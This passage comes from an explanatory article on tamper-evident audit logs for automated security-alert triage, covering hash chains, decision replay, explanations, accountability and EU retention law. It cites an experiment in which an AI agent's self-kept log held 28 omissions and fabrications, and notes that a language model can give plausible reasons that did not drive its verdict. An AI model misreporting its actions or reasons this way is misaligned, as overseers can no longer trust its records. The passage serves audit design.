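If an insider deletes entry 2, the numbering has a gap and entry 3 refers to a hash, 7c2e, that no remaining entry has. If he changes the name in entry 1, the entry no longer hashes to a41f. If he also replaces a41f with the new hash, entry 1 looks correct again, but entry 2 still refers to a41f.

He can avoid all this by recalculating every hash from the changed entry onwards. He can also delete entry 3, since entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without it. To detect either change, the company must keep a copy of the latest hash where he can't reach it. *aiAuthZ* suggests sending the copy to storage that nobody can overwrite or to a public log, while *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain. For most SOCs, locked storage run by somebody outside the team should be enough, and a blockchain adds little if the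 auditor already trusts that person. Who controls the log matters more than the technology, because an append-only log under the operator's own control still requires trust in the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

The interval between copies determines how many recent log entries an intruder can rewrite. A pipeline that makes 10,000 decisions a day and copies its latest hash every hour leaves up to about 417 entries exposed, while copying every minute leaves about seven.

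*NovaFabric* (2026), another system for sealing the records of AI agents, traces these methods back to older work on logging. In Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's scheme, a machine replaces its secret key after each entry and destroys the old one, so an attacker who takes over the machine at 03:00 can't forge the entry from 02:14. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach made it quicker to check one entry by arranging the hashes in a tree. In a log of 1.9 million closures, a check needs about 21 hashes, because 2²¹ is about 2.1 million.

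### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain can reveal changes made to a log after it was written, but not entries that were false or missing from the start. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which the log kept by an agent's own software contained 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, whereas a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

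*Agent Flight Recorder* excludes completeness from its goals, but *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. That claim can be true of the entries covered by a checkpoint, but not of an action that bypassed the logging program, because that action never changed any hash.

According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, one authentic log entry, together with a complete list of permissions, can prove that the model closed an alert it had no right to close. But the absence of such an entry doesn't prove that the model always stayed within its permissions. Proving that requires independent records that would have captured any violation.

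A SOC can detect some missing log entries by comparing counts. If the SIEM raised 10,000 alerts and the router's log contains 9,999 decisions, one decision is missing from the log. The router should also wait for the outside log to confirm each entry before it closes an alert. However, if the log fails, automatic closure then stops and every alert goes to people.

### Running the decision again

An investigator can test the March record by repeating the decision, which is easy with a classifier. If the saved features and model version don't produce 0.12 again, something in the record is wrong.

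Language models are less predictable. When Canale repeated one run of the triage stage at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, the verdicts on all 169 alerts were identical. If alerts vary independently, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as about 1.8%. Gemini 4 doesn't always repeat its answers at this setting, and the supplier may have changed or withdrawn the model by September.

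If the model calls the old alert malicious in September, that doesn't prove the March record is false. Running the model repeatedly on the alert is more useful for estimating how close the decision was. If it closes the alert in 12 of 20 runs, chance probably played a large part, and the SOC shouldn't have relied on a single answer. An investigation by an agent that uses tools is harder to repeat, because the agent's searches would now return September's data. The record therefore has to include what each search returned in March.

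### What explanations can establish

In the payroll case, the feature values can explain the score exactly. If the thief had used an unfamiliar browser instead of imitating the standard one, his score would have been 0.23 and the alert would have stayed open. This explains the model's decision, but it doesn't show whether 0.15 was a sensible threshold.

Decision trees and neural networks need more careful reading, because their features interact. Suppose a model scores a sign-in at 0.12 if either the device or the country is new, or if neither is, but at 0.38 if both are. Shapley values, a common way to divide a score among its features, average what each feature adds over every order of adding them. Each feature adds nothing if it comes first and 0.26 if it comes second, so each gets

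(0 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.13.

A familiar device would have lowered the score to 0.12 and closed the alert, but an investigator might conclude that it would have lowered the score to 0.25. The investigator can find the correct score directly by rerunning the model with only the device input changed.

Risk scores aren't probabilities, so they can also mislead someone who reads them months later. Canale's rarity-weighted fusion had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50%. Tuned graph fusion did better, at 0.10.

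A language model's written reasons are weaker evidence than feature values, since the model can produce a plausible reason that had no influence on its verdict. If the model's stated reason for closing an alert was a maintenance note, investigators can test that reason by running the alert ten times with the note and ten times without it. The note matters if the model closes the alert ten times with it and only once without it. If the model closes the alert nine times in both cases, the note wasn't necessary. The test provides little evidence about the original decision if the supplier has since replaced the model.

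### Who made the decision?

Several people share responsibility for the closure. A manager approved the threshold, somebody signed the model, and the night analyst suspended the payroll rule because a fault was producing thousands of alerts. The router only applied their decisions. If the record contains only the router's service account, the company can identify the program but not the people responsible.

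The label added at 09:10 is harder to attribute because four analysts share the account "soc-shift". The hash chain can prove that the entry contains this account name, but not which analyst added the label. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* rightly leaves identity, authorisation and accountability to separate controls. When an agent works under an analyst's name, it is similarly unclear which of them acted.

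Bulk closures cause a similar problem even when everyone has their own account. An analyst may search for alerts about hotel networks, select all 600 results and mark them benign with one click. The label store then contains 600 decisions in her name, although she may have opened none of the alerts. The record should include her search, the number of alerts it returned and the number she opened.

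The pipeline should also keep such labels separate from individual ones. In the earlier dilution example, dismissing 600 alerts unopened would cut the share investigated from 5% to 1.25%, below the 3% threshold, so one click could cause the pipeline to close the whole category.

If the company buys its monitoring from a provider, the evidence is also split between organisations. The company has the sign-in logs and the staff directory, the provider has the score and the closure policy, and a model supplier may have the prompt. If the company deletes its records after 12 months, the provider after 90 days and the model supplier after 30 days, only the company's records are left in September. An investigator could then establish that the thief signed in, but not why nobody responded.

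The contract should therefore set one retention period for the whole decision record and specify who may change each rule. An email asking for "less noise from payroll" is poor evidence that the customer agreed to automatic closure of payroll alerts. The provider also has to show each customer that customer's records without exposing anyone else's. *NovaFabric* keeps a separate log for each tenant, and *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each event so that the provider can disclose events one at a time.

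### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supplies. Most SOC models fall outside this group. Under Recital 55 of the Act, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*).

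The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of such components, including systems that help detect unauthorised access and decoys that neutralise threats in real time. So responding automatically to an attack doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. However, McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that the guidelines won't be legally binding.

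The important word is "solely". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes a system that monitors an electricity grid's networks and alerts security staff, and describes it as independent of the grid's control systems. A triage model that can isolate a grid-control computer doesn't have that independence, so its status is less certain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, also counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. An electricity company should get legal advice before it gives a model this power.

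A SOC model could also become high-risk if its use changes. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes workforce management among the Act's high-risk uses. Using alert scores to judge employees' conduct might fall into that category, even if the company bought the model to catch intruders.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep any logs they control for at least six months. In the payroll case, a company that kept its logs for exactly six months would be about to delete them when the auditor found the theft.

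The 2026 regulation postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500, systems already in service by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development.

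### Incident reports and data protection

NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, affects more SOCs than the AI Act does. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport, and companies that provide managed security services. Article 23 requires an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. If the payroll theft counts as significant and the company is covered, the reporting periods start in September. The final report must give the type of threat or the likely root cause, so the company has about a month to reconstruct the closure.

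Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 adds logging rules for managed security providers, cloud services and some other digital businesses. They have to log events such as sign-ins and administrators' actions, protect the logs from unauthorised changes, synchronise their clocks, and keep backups for a period they define in advance. The regulation doesn't set the length of that period. For other organisations covered by NIS2, much of the detail depends on national law, because NIS2 is a directive.

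However, Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows an organisation to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The article sets no fixed period, so the organisation has to choose one and justify it. Security is a legitimate reason to process such data, but it doesn't justify keeping all of them indefinitely. The 2026 regulation states that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected.

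### Keeping evidence but less personal data

This conflict is especially severe for automatic closures. No analyst has written notes on them, so the saved input may be the only evidence, yet nearly all of these closures concern people who did nothing wrong. A pipeline that closes 9,899 alerts a day accumulates about 1.8 million records in six months. If one alert a day is real and the pipeline misses 2% of real alerts, three or four of these records would concern an attack.

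Each extra month of keeping records helps less than the one before. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the remaining undetected break-ins are discovered every two months. After six months, 12.5% remain undetected, and after a year about 1.6%. Extending retention from six months to a year would preserve the evidence for another 11% of break-ins, but a second year would add less than 2% and double the amount of personal data held. A SOC's own past incidents would be a better guide than these figures, though it may have only a few.

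Different parts of the record can have different periods. The company in the example might choose these:

| Part of the record | Kept for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, versions, rules, verdict, acting identity and hashes | Three years | SOC managers and auditors |
| Feature values | One year | Investigators |
| Full alert text or prompt | One year, encrypted | Investigators, with a colleague's approval |
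| Analysts' notes about individuals | One year, encrypted | Investigators, with a colleague's approval |

When somebody discovers an incident, the company should stop deleting related records at once. It should also log each time someone reads the encrypted parts, because an employee could otherwise use them to track a colleague's travels. The three-year part also contains personal data, since it shows what each analyst did and when.

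Deleting an entry would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating the chain from hashes of the content and storing the encrypted content alongside. After the retention period, it erases the encrypted content and records the erasure as a new entry, and the chain can still be verified. *Mandato* also replaces sensitive values with hashes, so someone who kept the original value can later prove that it matches the hash.

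Hashed names have the same weakness as hashed network addresses, because anyone can hash the whole staff directory and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to each item before hashing prevents this, as long as the company destroys that value along with the content.

Erasure also permanently removes some of the evidence. If the auditor had discovered the theft two years later, the company could still have proved that the router closed the alert while the payroll rule was suspended, but it could no longer have checked whether the thief's browser text changed the router's decision.
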